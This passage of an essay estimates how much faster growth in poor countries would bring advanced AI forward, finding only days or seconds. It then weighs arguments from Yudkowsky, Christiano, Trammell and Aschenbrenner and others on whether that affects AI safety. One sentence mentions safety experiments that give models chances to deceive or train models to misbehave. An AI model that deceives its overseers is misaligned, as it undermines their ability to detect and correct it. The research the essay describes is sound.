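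Taiwan, South Korea and China stand out because they succeeded in this industry, so they can't show how often growth leads to such success. A fairer test starts with all the economies that grew quickly. In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of economists and policymakers, listed thirteen that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since 1950.

| Part in AI today | Economies on the list |
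|---|---|
| Supplies something that would be very hard to replace, or builds leading models | China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Packages or makes less advanced chips, or hosts many data centres | Malaysia, Singapore |
| Little or no direct part | Botswana, Brazil, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malta, Oman, Thailand |

Sorting them this way takes some judgement, since Thailand, for example, makes many of the hard drives that data centres use. But even among the fastest-growing economies of the past 75 years, only about a third came to play an important role in AI. Botswana grew rich from diamonds and Oman from oil, and neither industry leads naturally to making chips. Japan also had a large industrial economy before the Second World War, so it was rebuilding as much as developing.

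Most countries grow more slowly than Taiwan, South Korea and China did. The Dominican Republic, Turkey and Bangladesh are all far richer than they were in 1960, but frontier AI would look much the same if they hadn't grown. The average effect of growth on AI therefore depends heavily on a few successes that would have been hard to predict. In 1960, many foreign advisers expected South Korea to depend on aid for a long time.

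### How long the climb took, and how much time is left

South Korea moved fastest. Samsung became the world's largest maker of memory chips in 1993, 19 years after it entered the business. In Taiwan, TSMC was successful by the 1990s but clearly overtook Intel in manufacturing only around 2018, 45 years after the government founded ITRI. China produced DeepSeek-R1 47 years after it began its reforms in 1978, and Raschka puts the model 130 days behind the best closed models when it was released.

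A country that started in 2026 would reach the front in 2045 at South Korea's speed, 2071 at Taiwan's and 2073 at China's. The South Korean and Taiwanese dates assume that it starts with incomes like theirs in the early 1970s, when they were already well above the poorest countries. Vietnam is at about that level today. Starting with incomes like theirs in 1960 would add more than a decade.

If several well-known forecasts are right, advanced AI will arrive before a country that starts building a chip industry now has its first working factory. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, will exist before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel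 expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Even TSMC, with all its experience, took more than four years from announcing its first factory in Arizona to making chips there.

Other forecasts are later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil thinks full automation is equally likely to come before or after 2040. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform very good professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. The institute collected these answers in April and May 2026, before some of the year's largest advances in mathematics.

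A new country that took 19 years to reach the frontier, as South Korea did, would get there shortly before the dates in that survey. If it took as long as Taiwan or China, it would arrive well after them. Growth that begins now can therefore add a new frontier country in time only if advanced AI is still decades away. The survey's estimates allow for this, since a median date of 2050 leaves a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives later.

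An AI company can grow much faster than a chip industry, which is the main reason to doubt this comparison. Moonshot and DeepSeek both started in 2023 and were close behind the American leaders within three years. But China already had excellent universities, rich investors and experienced software companies, which had taken decades to develop. A poor country would need most of them before it could repeat what Moonshot did. AI may speed up development by giving every country cheap expertise, though the leading countries will use the same tools to move further ahead.

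The chance for any one country is small. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI arrives after 2060, and a 10% chance that a country whose growth picks up now keeps growing at 7% for 25 years. If 4 in 13 countries that sustain such growth gain an important part in AI, the combined chance is roughly 1%. Faster growth across the whole developing world would give dozens of countries that chance, so the total could be several times higher. But a new supplier would be joining an industry that already had many others, so its arrival would matter less than Taiwan's did.

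### Could India be the exception?

India is the developing country most likely to reach the frontier in time. It has as many people as China, a large software industry and a government that wants both chips and AI models. Many of its people already use AI, although they pay very little for it, and foreign companies plan large data centres there.

India's chip industry is still young. The Tata group is building the country's first large commercial chip factory in Gujarat with help from Powerchip, a Taiwanese company. The factory will use technology that TSMC first sold in 2011 or earlier, which is good enough for cars and household appliances but not for AI processors. Indian companies have trained their own AI models, with some government help, but none of these models has been at the frontier. An Indian AI lab could catch up sooner than an Indian chipmaker by buying Nvidia chips and building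 on published models such as Kimi, if the American government allowed the chip sales.

China's income per person is nearly five times India's. If India's grows by 5% a year, it will reach China's present level in about 33 years, in 2059. At 6%, it will take about 27 years, until 2053. Almost no policy or charity could raise growth by a percentage point for a generation, and even that would come too late to affect AI on most current forecasts.

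India could have an earlier effect through its emigrants. Indians receive about 70% of America's H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, and many of them work in technology. Growth would let India educate more engineers, some of whom would join American laboratories. It would also create better jobs in Bangalore and Hyderabad, so more engineers might stay. Few of the extra students would graduate in the next few years, so during that time growth could slow American AI companies very slightly by keeping engineers in India.

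## How much sooner would advanced AI arrive?

Growth in poor countries seems likely to change AI companies' sales, borrowing costs and supplies by well under 1%. How much sooner advanced AI would arrive as a result depends on how fast AI is already advancing. If AI companies double their spending every year, a slightly larger budget lets them reach any given level of spending only a few days earlier.

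### From extra spending to an earlier date

Suppose an AI ability, such as matching the best human experts, arrives when effective compute reaches a certain threshold, and effective compute grows exponentially:

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> *e*<sup>*gt*</sup>

Here *C*<sub>0</sub> is today's effective compute, *t* is the time in years and *g* is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. The value of *g* is ln 2 (about 0.69) if effective compute doubles every year and ln 10 (about 2.3) if it grows tenfold.

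Now suppose growth in poor countries raises AI spending by a fraction *x*, and effective compute rises by the same fraction. Effective compute is then always 1 + *x* times as high as it would have been, so it reaches the threshold earlier by

Δ*t* = ln(1 + *x*) / *g*

years. This is just the time AI would have needed to grow by *x* anyway. The threshold cancels out, so we don't need to know how much compute advanced AI requires. If spending doubles every year and progress depends on spending alone, 1% more spending brings the date forward by about five days. Even doubling all AI spending overnight would bring it forward by only one year.

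The rise has to last, with AI companies spending 1% more than they otherwise would in every year until the ability arrives.

When growth works through sales, *x* is the product of three numbers:

*x* = *s* × *ε* × *y*

where *s* is the developing economies' share of AI spending, *ε* is the elasticity of AI investment with respect to market size, and *y* is the rise in incomes. This assumes that people spend the same share of their income on AI as they get richer. That is a compromise, since AI use seems to rise more slowly than income and app spending seems to rise faster.

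### How fast spending and effective compute are growing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $359 billion on capital goods in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). They plan to spend about twice that in 2026. The market-research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to increase their capital expenditure by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion. It forecasts that this spending will rise by another 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

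Doubling is faster than the recent average. Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has grown by 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Spending on compute is growing faster at the leading laboratories, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

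Effective compute grows faster than spending because chips and algorithms also improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the cost of training the most capable models rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. Multiplied together, these figures imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures. The total computing power of new AI chips grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year.

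Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. That makes algorithms 1.7 to 2.5 times as efficient each year. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, uses a factor of five per year in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

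Effective compute grows about fourfold a year if we combine the lowest of these figures for compute and algorithms, and 25-fold if we combine the highest. Tenfold is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. METR's own assumptions, 2.6-fold for compute and fivefold for algorithms, give 13-fold.

### What a decade of faster growth would do

Suppose developing economies grow by one extra percentage point a year for ten years, which leaves incomes about 10% higher. If these economies account for 5% of AI spending and AI investment rises in proportion to the market, investment rises by 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). If spending doubles every year and progress depends only on spending, advanced AI arrives 2.6 days sooner. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it arrives 19 hours sooner.

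For a high case, suppose the share is 20%, incomes rise by 20% and the elasticity is 1.5, which makes *x* 6%. A 20% share is a little more than these countries' share of world output, so this case assumes that a dollar earned in Nepal contributes at least as much to AI as a dollar earned in California. An elasticity of 1.5 is higher than most estimates from drug research. Even so, the date moves by only about a month.

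| Yearly growth in whatever drives AI progress | Central case (*x* = 0.5%) | High case (*x* = 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (effective compute, on METR's assumptions) | 17 hours | 8 days |
| Tenfold (effective compute, middle of the range) | 19 hours | 9 days |
| 100% (the four companies' spending in 2026) | 2.6 days | 31 days |
| 60% (TrendForce's spending forecast for 2027) | 3.9 days | 45 days |
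| 23% | 8.8 days | 103 days |
| 5% | 37 days | 1.2 years |

The central estimate of 2.6 days is probably too high for the next few years. While chips are scarce, AI investment may respond only half as strongly to a larger market, which would cut the estimate to 1.3 days.

Advanced AI may also arrive before the decade is over. METR's model gives a median date of 2032 for AI that can do 99% of AI research and development. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so income earned after 2030 would have little effect by 2032. If the faster growth began in 2027, incomes would be only 4% higher by 2030. In the central case, advanced AI would then arrive only about one day sooner.

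### What if AI progress slows down?

AI companies can't double their spending every year for long. If TrendForce's nine companies did so from $957 billion in 2026, they would spend over $15 trillion in 2030, about half of what the American economy now produces in a year.

Cash is already becoming a limit on large cloud companies' spending. Epoch AI found that their capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year between 2023 and early 2026, while the cash from their operations grew by about 23% a year. On those trends, capital expenditure will exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow for a while, but if their spending eventually grew only as fast as their cash, the central estimate is that faster growth in poor countries would bring advanced AI about nine days sooner.

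The leading laboratories may grow more slowly once they can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI notes that speeding up total chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

In the slowest case in the table, AI spending grows by only 5% a year and progress depends on spending alone. The industry then takes 37 days to grow by 0.5%, compared with 2.6 days when spending doubles each year. In the high case, growth in poor countries brings advanced AI 1.2 years sooner.

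Slower progress also gives the extra income more time to build up. One extra percentage point of growth a year leaves incomes 35% higher after 30 years, compared with 10% after ten. If developing economies account for 5% of AI spending and the elasticity is one, *x* is about 1.7% and advanced AI arrives about four months sooner. Their share of spending would probably also rise over 30 years, which would make the shift larger.

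Shifts this large require both spending growth of 5% and chips and algorithms that improve only through extra spending. If a dollar bought 49% more computing each year regardless of what AI companies spent, the central shift would fall from 37 days to about four, and the high case from 1.2 years to under seven weeks. So growth in poor countries moves the date by months only if overall AI progress becomes slow.

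### Do published models give similar answers?

In the formula, *g* could be the growth rate of spending, of compute or of effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reason to prefer one of the slower rates. It studies the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

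In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments that also use compute:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of algorithms, *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, *A* eventually grows *λ*/*β* times as fast. Whitfill and Snodin's paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI.

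At that ratio, 1% more compute eventually leads to about 0.95% better algorithms, so effective compute rises by 1.95%. But effective compute also grows 1.95 times as fast as compute, so the two effects cancel and the correct *g* is the growth rate of compute alone. The central shift is then two days if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or just over one day if it grows fivefold. Similarly, if chips improve only because companies spend more, *g* falls to the growth rate of spending, and the shift is 2.6 days. The estimate falls below a day only if algorithms improve at their present speed however much companies spend.

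We can also check the central case without the formula. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more training compute, with the same algorithms, lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. If total compute rises by 0.5% and algorithms improve in response, the time horizon lengthens by about 0.44%. It already grows by about 0.33% a day, so this increase equals 1.4 days of growth.

The 0.45% figure comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which allowed comparisons between larger and smaller models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive. Their main model also treats compute as the only limit on research. When they add human researchers, they estimate that halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, which implies that the shift would be only about a tenth smaller.

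Their forecasts also show that a lasting change in the growth rate of compute could move the date by years. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delays are this long because the effect of slower growth adds up every year, whereas *x* raises the level of compute only once.

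*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, makes a similar comparison. Going from a model with a 39-minute horizon to one that can do month-long tasks takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If each doubling took 10% longer, that date would be nearly six months later, while a starting horizon 0.5% longer would bring it forward by about a day and a half.

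Faster growth in poor countries raises the growth rate of AI spending for a time, but by very little. One extra percentage point of growth in 5% of the market adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual growth rate, which is currently about 100%.

METR's model includes AI that helps improve AI, which could in principle magnify a small change. As AI takes over more research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and algorithms improve faster. But faster progress also increases *g*, so a given amount of extra compute saves less time. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold a year in the early 2030s. If compute were always 0.5% higher than that, advanced AI could arrive no more than about three days sooner in the model.

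Other uncertainties in these models are far larger. According to METR's note, changing a single parameter in a larger model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. When the AI Futures Project replaced its previous model with this one, its forecast for that date became three to five years later. Even three years is more than 400 times the central estimate of 2.6 days.

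### Could growth in poor countries delay AI instead?

The formula assumes that AI companies can turn extra money into extra compute at a constant price. In practice, some of the money would push up the price of chips. *GATE* allows for this with a cost that rises faster the more quickly companies expand. If they add a fraction *u* of their existing compute in a year, and we take the model's adjustment period to be one year, the cost is proportional to

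(1 + *u*)<sup>*χ*</sup> − 1

where *χ* is greater than 2. The world's AI compute has been growing more than threefold a year, and *GATE* assumes that about 30% of existing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete annually. Together these put *u* at about 1.5. If *χ* is only just above 2, 1% more spending buys about 0.7% more compute. If *χ* is 3, it buys about 0.5% more. The central shift falls from 2.6 days to 1.8 or 1.4.

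Extra spending on chip research gradually makes up for a little of what AI companies lose to higher prices. With *GATE*'s default settings, 1% more spending raises the yearly improvement in chips from 27.5% to about 27.54%, so after five years chips are about 0.2% better than they would have been. Whitfill and colleagues find that algorithms adjust within months, so much of the uncertainty is about how quickly research responds.

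Growing countries also compete with AI companies for capital and components, so faster growth could delay advanced AI overall. The next table applies the formula to the earlier rough estimates for a decade of faster growth, assuming AI spending doubles every year.

| Effect of faster growth in developing economies | Change in AI spending or compute | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| More sales, with an elasticity between a quarter and one | +0.13% to +0.5% | 0.7 to 2.6 days sooner |
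| More lending to the rest of the world | +0.4% | 2 days sooner |
| More borrowing from the rest of the world | −0.4% | 2 days later |
| More demand for memory chips | −0.2% | 1 day later |

These countries can't become both larger net lenders and larger net borrowers. If they borrow more, compete for memory chips and add few sales, advanced AI arrives about two and a half days later. If they lend more, add many sales and don't compete for memory chips, it arrives nearly five days sooner. The memory estimate applies only while factories can't expand, so a delay is more likely in the next few years than in the 2030s.

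The table leaves out the small chance that growth produces another Taiwan. Suppose faster growth across the developing world gives a 3% chance of a new supplier or rival that brings advanced AI forward by four months. That adds three or four days to the average speedup, but only if advanced AI is still decades away, because a new chip industry takes so long to build. Unlike the other effects, this one would probably be either zero or several months.

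### How much difference does one donation make?

Cash transfers are a useful example because economists have measured how much they raise local output. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied payments by the charity GiveDirectly in 653 villages in western Kenya in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). Co-author Paul Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly.

GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in three payments over eight months. It chose households with thatched roofs, which were about a third of all households in the area. The money equalled roughly 75% of a recipient household's yearly spending. In the twelve months when GiveDirectly sent the most money, the payments came to about 16% of the yearly output of the villages that received them.

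The researchers wanted to know how the cash affected neighbours as well as recipients, so they randomised twice. They first divided the area into 68 groups of villages and randomly chose 33 to receive more cash. GiveDirectly then paid eligible households in two-thirds of the villages in those groups and one-third of the villages in the other 35, again chosen at random. By comparing places with more and less cash nearby, the researchers could trace how the money spread as people spent it in local shops and workshops.

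About eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, while prices had risen by only about 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of cash raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months, and they got nearly the same figure whether they added up spending or incomes. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.39, partly because they had little data on the first few months. When they left out the first nine months, the two methods gave $2.07 and $1.44.

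If a $100 million donation has the same effect, it raises output by $250 million. Developing economies outside China produce roughly $20 trillion a year, so their output rises by 0.00125%. With a 5% share of AI spending and an elasticity of one, *x* is 0.0000625%. If AI spending doubles every year, the donation brings advanced AI forward by 28 seconds.

That is too high, because the formula treats the gain as permanent. The $250 million is the total over 29 months, so the calculation would be right only if the villages produced that much extra every year. The trial gives little reason to expect this. Local businesses sold more but hardly increased their investment, and recipients did not work noticeably more. Output was still higher two years after the payments, so the full effect may be somewhat larger than measured, but that is far from a permanent rise.

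If AI companies instead receive the extra money only once, and advanced AI arrives five years later, their annual spending will by then be 32 times as high. The compute they bought with the extra money will be a tiny part of the total, so the shift falls to about 0.6 seconds, or to less than 0.2 seconds if chips lose 30% of their value each year, as *GATE* assumes.

Even these figures depend on the assumption that the villagers spend the same share of their extra income on AI as the average person in a developing economy. Ninety-eight per cent of the households farmed, and the average person surveyed had about five years of schooling. About four-fifths of recipients' spending went on locally produced goods and services.

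The donation could also delay AI slightly, depending on what the donor would have done with the money. American customers supply about two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue, and the American economy produces around $30 trillion a year. At that ratio of revenue to output, a dollar spent in the United States brings AI companies about nine times as much as a dollar of output in developing economies. If the donor would otherwise have spent the $100 million in the United States, AI companies would lose more from that lost spending than they would gain from $250 million of extra output in Kenya.

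## Would an earlier arrival make AI less safe?

Faster growth in the developing world would probably move the arrival of advanced AI by a few days, and a large donation would move it by seconds. Whether that matters depends on what people would have done with the time. Some safety researchers think each extra year before advanced AI would lower the chance of disaster. Others think faster economic growth makes the world safer, even from AI.

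### Why a faster economy might hurt safety research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on AI safety, made the best-known argument for slower growth in 2013. He called an advanced AI "friendly" if its goals were good for people and would stay that way, and he thought the future depended on whether a friendly or an unfriendly one came first. His argument has five steps:

1. To build a friendly AI, researchers need a theory of how a system can keep improving its own design without losing its goals. They may also need a better way to give it the right goals in the first place.
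2. Such a theory depends on insights that build on one another. Nobody can start on the fifth insight before someone has had the fourth, so extra researchers save little time.
3. An unfriendly AI needs no such theory. Many teams can work on it at once and put together whatever works.
4. Unfriendly AI probably also gains more from raw computing power.
5. A faster-growing economy supplies more researchers and computers each year, so it speeds up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

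For example, the theory might take 20 years however many people work on it, while an unfriendly AI takes a million person-years of work. With 50,000 people working on AI, both would be ready after 20 years. If growth raised that number to 55,000, the unfriendly AI would be ready after about 18 years, nearly two years before the theory.

Growth also pays for more safety research, but Yudkowsky argued that it pays for every kind of AI research and most helps the kind that can be divided among many people. He said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in 2035. He opposed trying to slow the world economy because he thought the attempt would be risky and have very little effect. He asked only whether a good person should avoid chances to speed it up, and donors to development face much the same question.

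### Does growth add researchers or make each one faster?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepted the rest of the argument for the sake of discussion but thought the last step was backwards. If the population stays the same, economic growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. For example, a researcher with a self-driving car can think on the way to work. Even if the number of AI researchers stays the same, each gets further before retiring and being replaced by someone who has to start learning from the beginning. One person can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel. Grace thinks growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because people can do more each year.

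This reply works well for growth that makes AI researchers more productive, but less well for growth in poor countries. A new road in Ethiopia doesn't save time for a researcher in San Francisco, but it may help a few more Ethiopians become engineers and give AI companies slightly more money for staff and chips. Both changes would put more people and machines to work at the same time, as Yudkowsky feared, though the effect would be tiny.

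### Would fewer things go wrong before AI arrives?

Paul Christiano, a critic of the argument, thought there was less than a 1% chance that every step of it holds. He doubted, among other things, that AI safety would depend on a theory of stable goals and that the work being done in 2013 would be very relevant to the AI that eventually arrived. He guessed that even if every step held, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002% worse, or 0.00002% after allowing for the low odds.

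Yudkowsky replied by merging two of the steps, dismissing another as irrelevant and giving odds of at least 5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 for the rest. Converted to probabilities and multiplied together, these come to about 50%. The two men's estimates of the probability that the argument held at all therefore differed by a factor of at least 50.

Christiano also questioned whether more researchers would make a field less safe. He argued that nobody would expect engineers to understand a dam less well because more of them were working on it.

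His other main reply was that growth speeds up some things more than others. If it sped up everything equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and nobody would be safer or less safe. Growth mostly speeds up what people are trying to do, such as research, education and better government. Wars and accidents don't become more frequent in the same proportion, and ageing and natural disasters may not speed up at all. A world that reaches advanced AI after 20 years instead of 22 has therefore had two fewer years in which a war or some other crisis could start, so its leaders are more likely to be able to give AI their full attention.

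Yudkowsky asked exactly how this would help. He argued that more capital and better computer science would also bring dangerous AI closer, and that many rich, friendly countries already ignored the policies he favoured. Christiano replied that, for example, a laboratory deciding whether to switch on a risky system might choose to wait, or researchers might listen to a correct argument that one design was safer than another. Yudkowsky answered that people would face those decisions at the same stage of scientific progress however fast the economy grew, and that faster growth would leave them fewer years to prepare.

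This dispute grew out of an older disagreement. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI might improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, which would make one technical problem decisive. Christiano thought this unlikely, so he gave more weight to the general condition of society. By the end of the debate, Yudkowsky said it had made him question his conclusion but not reject it.

### What has changed since 2013

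In 2013, safety researchers had no AI system that could hold a long conversation or write a useful program, so many of them worked on mathematics. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers give a model chances to deceive them, study its internal calculations, or train a small model to misbehave and check whether their tests detect it. Many teams can do this work at once, and it requires a lot of compute, so both of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that growth favours unsafe AI are weaker than they were.

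Safety researchers also learn more from advanced models than from simple ones. The newsletter *AN 80: Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention* summarised conversations with four people, including Christiano, who were relatively optimistic about AI. They expected the safety problem to become easier to solve once researchers had more evidence about powerful systems. If that is right, studying nearly dangerous models for a year would help safety research much more than waiting another year for them to arrive.

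Growth in poor countries would barely shorten that later, more valuable time. If AI companies always have 0.5% more compute, every new model arrives a few days early, including those that researchers use for experiments, so the time between the first really informative model and the first dangerous one stays almost the same. Most of the lost days come from the earlier period, when researchers have only weaker models to study.

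Some preparation doesn't speed up when models improve faster. Parliaments still need time to pass laws, and new researchers still need years of training. Yudkowsky's argument would also still apply if experiments never produced the insight that safety required. The same newsletter reports Christiano's view that a clearly defined problem in algorithms usually takes less than ten years to solve, unless it is provably impossible. If AI safety turns out to be messier than that, he expects it to become a long list of fairly easy tasks, which many people could share. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, thought AI built with methods like today's probably couldn't be made safe. For someone who agrees with MIRI, a few more days would matter only if people used them to change course.

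### A model in which faster growth makes survival more likely

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner studied the question mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Their model covers every danger that people create, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases.

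They begin with state risk. Each level of technology, *A*, has a yearly risk *δ*(*A*). If *v*(*A*) is the speed at which technology advances from that level, the risk adds up to

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*

and the chance of surviving for ever is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. Speed is in the denominator, so moving faster through a dangerous period lowers the total. For instance, a stretch of technology that carries a yearly risk of 0.2% and takes 50 years to cross leaves a 90% chance of survival. If people cross it in 25 years, the chance is 95%.

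This helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually, at any speed. Stopping doesn't help either, because people would live with today's risk for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924, when the yearly risk may have been much lower. People would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

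### Why richer people might buy more safety

To explain why technology might become safe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. If the planner keeps a share *x* of what people could consume, then

*C* = *A x* and *δ* = *k A*<sup>*α*</sup> *x*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *C* is consumption and *k* is a constant. New technology makes the world more dangerous (*α* is above 0), but the planner can always lower the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety (*β* is greater than *α*). Each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before (*β* is above 1).

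The result depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1.5, a typical estimate in economics, then doubling someone's consumption makes another dollar worth about 65% less to them. In this model, a poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the income. As it gets richer, it values extra income less and has more to lose, so it gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. If *γ* is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever, but if *γ* is 1 or below, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

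Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with an example in which the yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The gain depends on safety measures keeping up with technology. In one of their counterexamples, safety improves at a fixed pace over the years, whatever happens to the rest of technology:

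*δ* = *A* / (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>

The chance of survival is about 14% if technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, and zero if it grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry, since his safety theory also takes a fixed number of years while AI gets faster.

### What if the danger comes from the step itself?

Transition risk describes AI better, because much of the danger may come from building and releasing a new kind of system. To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the yearly risk by *v*<sup>*ζ*</sup>, where *ζ* (zeta) measures how much more dangerous it is to develop technology quickly. The table shows what happens if progress is twice as fast and safety policy stays the same.

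| *ζ* | Yearly risk | Time exposed to it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | half | 29% lower |
| 1 | twice as high | half | unchanged |
| 2 | four times as high | half | twice as high |

If *ζ* is 1, each new technology carries the same risk of catastrophe whether the technologies arrive a day or a year apart. If haste makes developers careless, *ζ* is above 1 and faster development raises the risk.

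A planner who responds to faster progress by spending more on safety can change this. Once the planner has started to reduce risk, a brief acceleration lowers the total as long as *ζ* is below

1 + *β* / (*γ* − 1)

which is 5 when *β* is 2 and *γ* is 1.5. The threshold is this high partly because a single safety measure in the model protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't treat this part of the model as a thorough study, and they conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

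In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reached a similar view, writing in the abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of experiments. In that case, there is a best speed, above which the harm from going faster outweighs the benefit of leaving today's dangers behind sooner.

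The model also describes technology advancing everywhere. Catch-up growth could be better for safety, because it makes people richer without new and dangerous inventions. But even if people in a richer Bangladesh wanted American and Chinese laboratories to build AI carefully, they would have little say over it.

### Rivals don't behave like a single planner

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, thinks that assuming a single planner for the whole world leaves out nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would never have built nuclear weapons to use against itself, and would have spent far more on preventing pandemics. Countries and companies take these risks because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Getting richer doesn't remove that fear, so rich countries may keep racing to build dangerous technology.

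A defender of the model replied that people's short-sightedness matters more than rivalry between countries. The United States might pay ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, but thousands of times as much if it cared about future generations as much as the present one. Shulman answered that caring about the distant future can make rivalry worse, because controlling that future then seems more valuable. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war to avert lasting tyranny. Shulman also thought that a world government with no special concern for future generations would still delay AI if there were even a 1% chance of it destroying society.

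Shulman's argument is more convincing for AI, because the companies that build it are among the richest in history and are still racing one another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026) also find that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the Kuznets curve may not hold if countries don't coordinate, or if an AI's values become fixed before people understand the danger.

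A later critique, which Trammell helped with, judged that an earlier version of the model should change readers' minds only slightly. Its main objection was that the model assumes a fixed relationship between production and danger, and between spending and safety, when both depend on which technologies people invent first. The critique still accepted that richer people would want to spend more on safety, and that a period of danger followed by safety was plausible. It also conceded that the model would be of little use for understanding AI if Yudkowsky was right about safety research.

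Another problem is that the long-term benefits of growth might come too late. One commenter on an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when many people expected advanced AI within decades. Another, who defended the model, agreed that these benefits might never arrive if AI came in the next 50 to 100 years.

### Karnofsky's case for development

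Holden Karnofsky defended development in a 2013 blog post that Open Philanthropy, the large donor he went on to lead, later republished. He argued that some dangers, such as asteroids and natural pandemics, clearly become easier to handle as the world gets richer. For dangers that technology makes worse, faster development brings both the danger and the remedy sooner, so people spend less time exposed to the danger without a remedy. A richer world may be able to design a deadly virus sooner, but it will also have better vaccines sooner. Karnofsky thought that nobody had yet imagined many of the worst dangers, and that general wealth and knowledge were the best preparation for them.

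Karnofsky made an exception for cases in which people have identified a danger before the technology exists and have a promising plan that needs time. Slower development could then be safer, but he knew of no compelling example in 2013. AI may now be one, because researchers described the danger long before the technology existed and thousands of people are working on the problem. They still disagree about whether any of their plans is promising, so the exception applies only in part.

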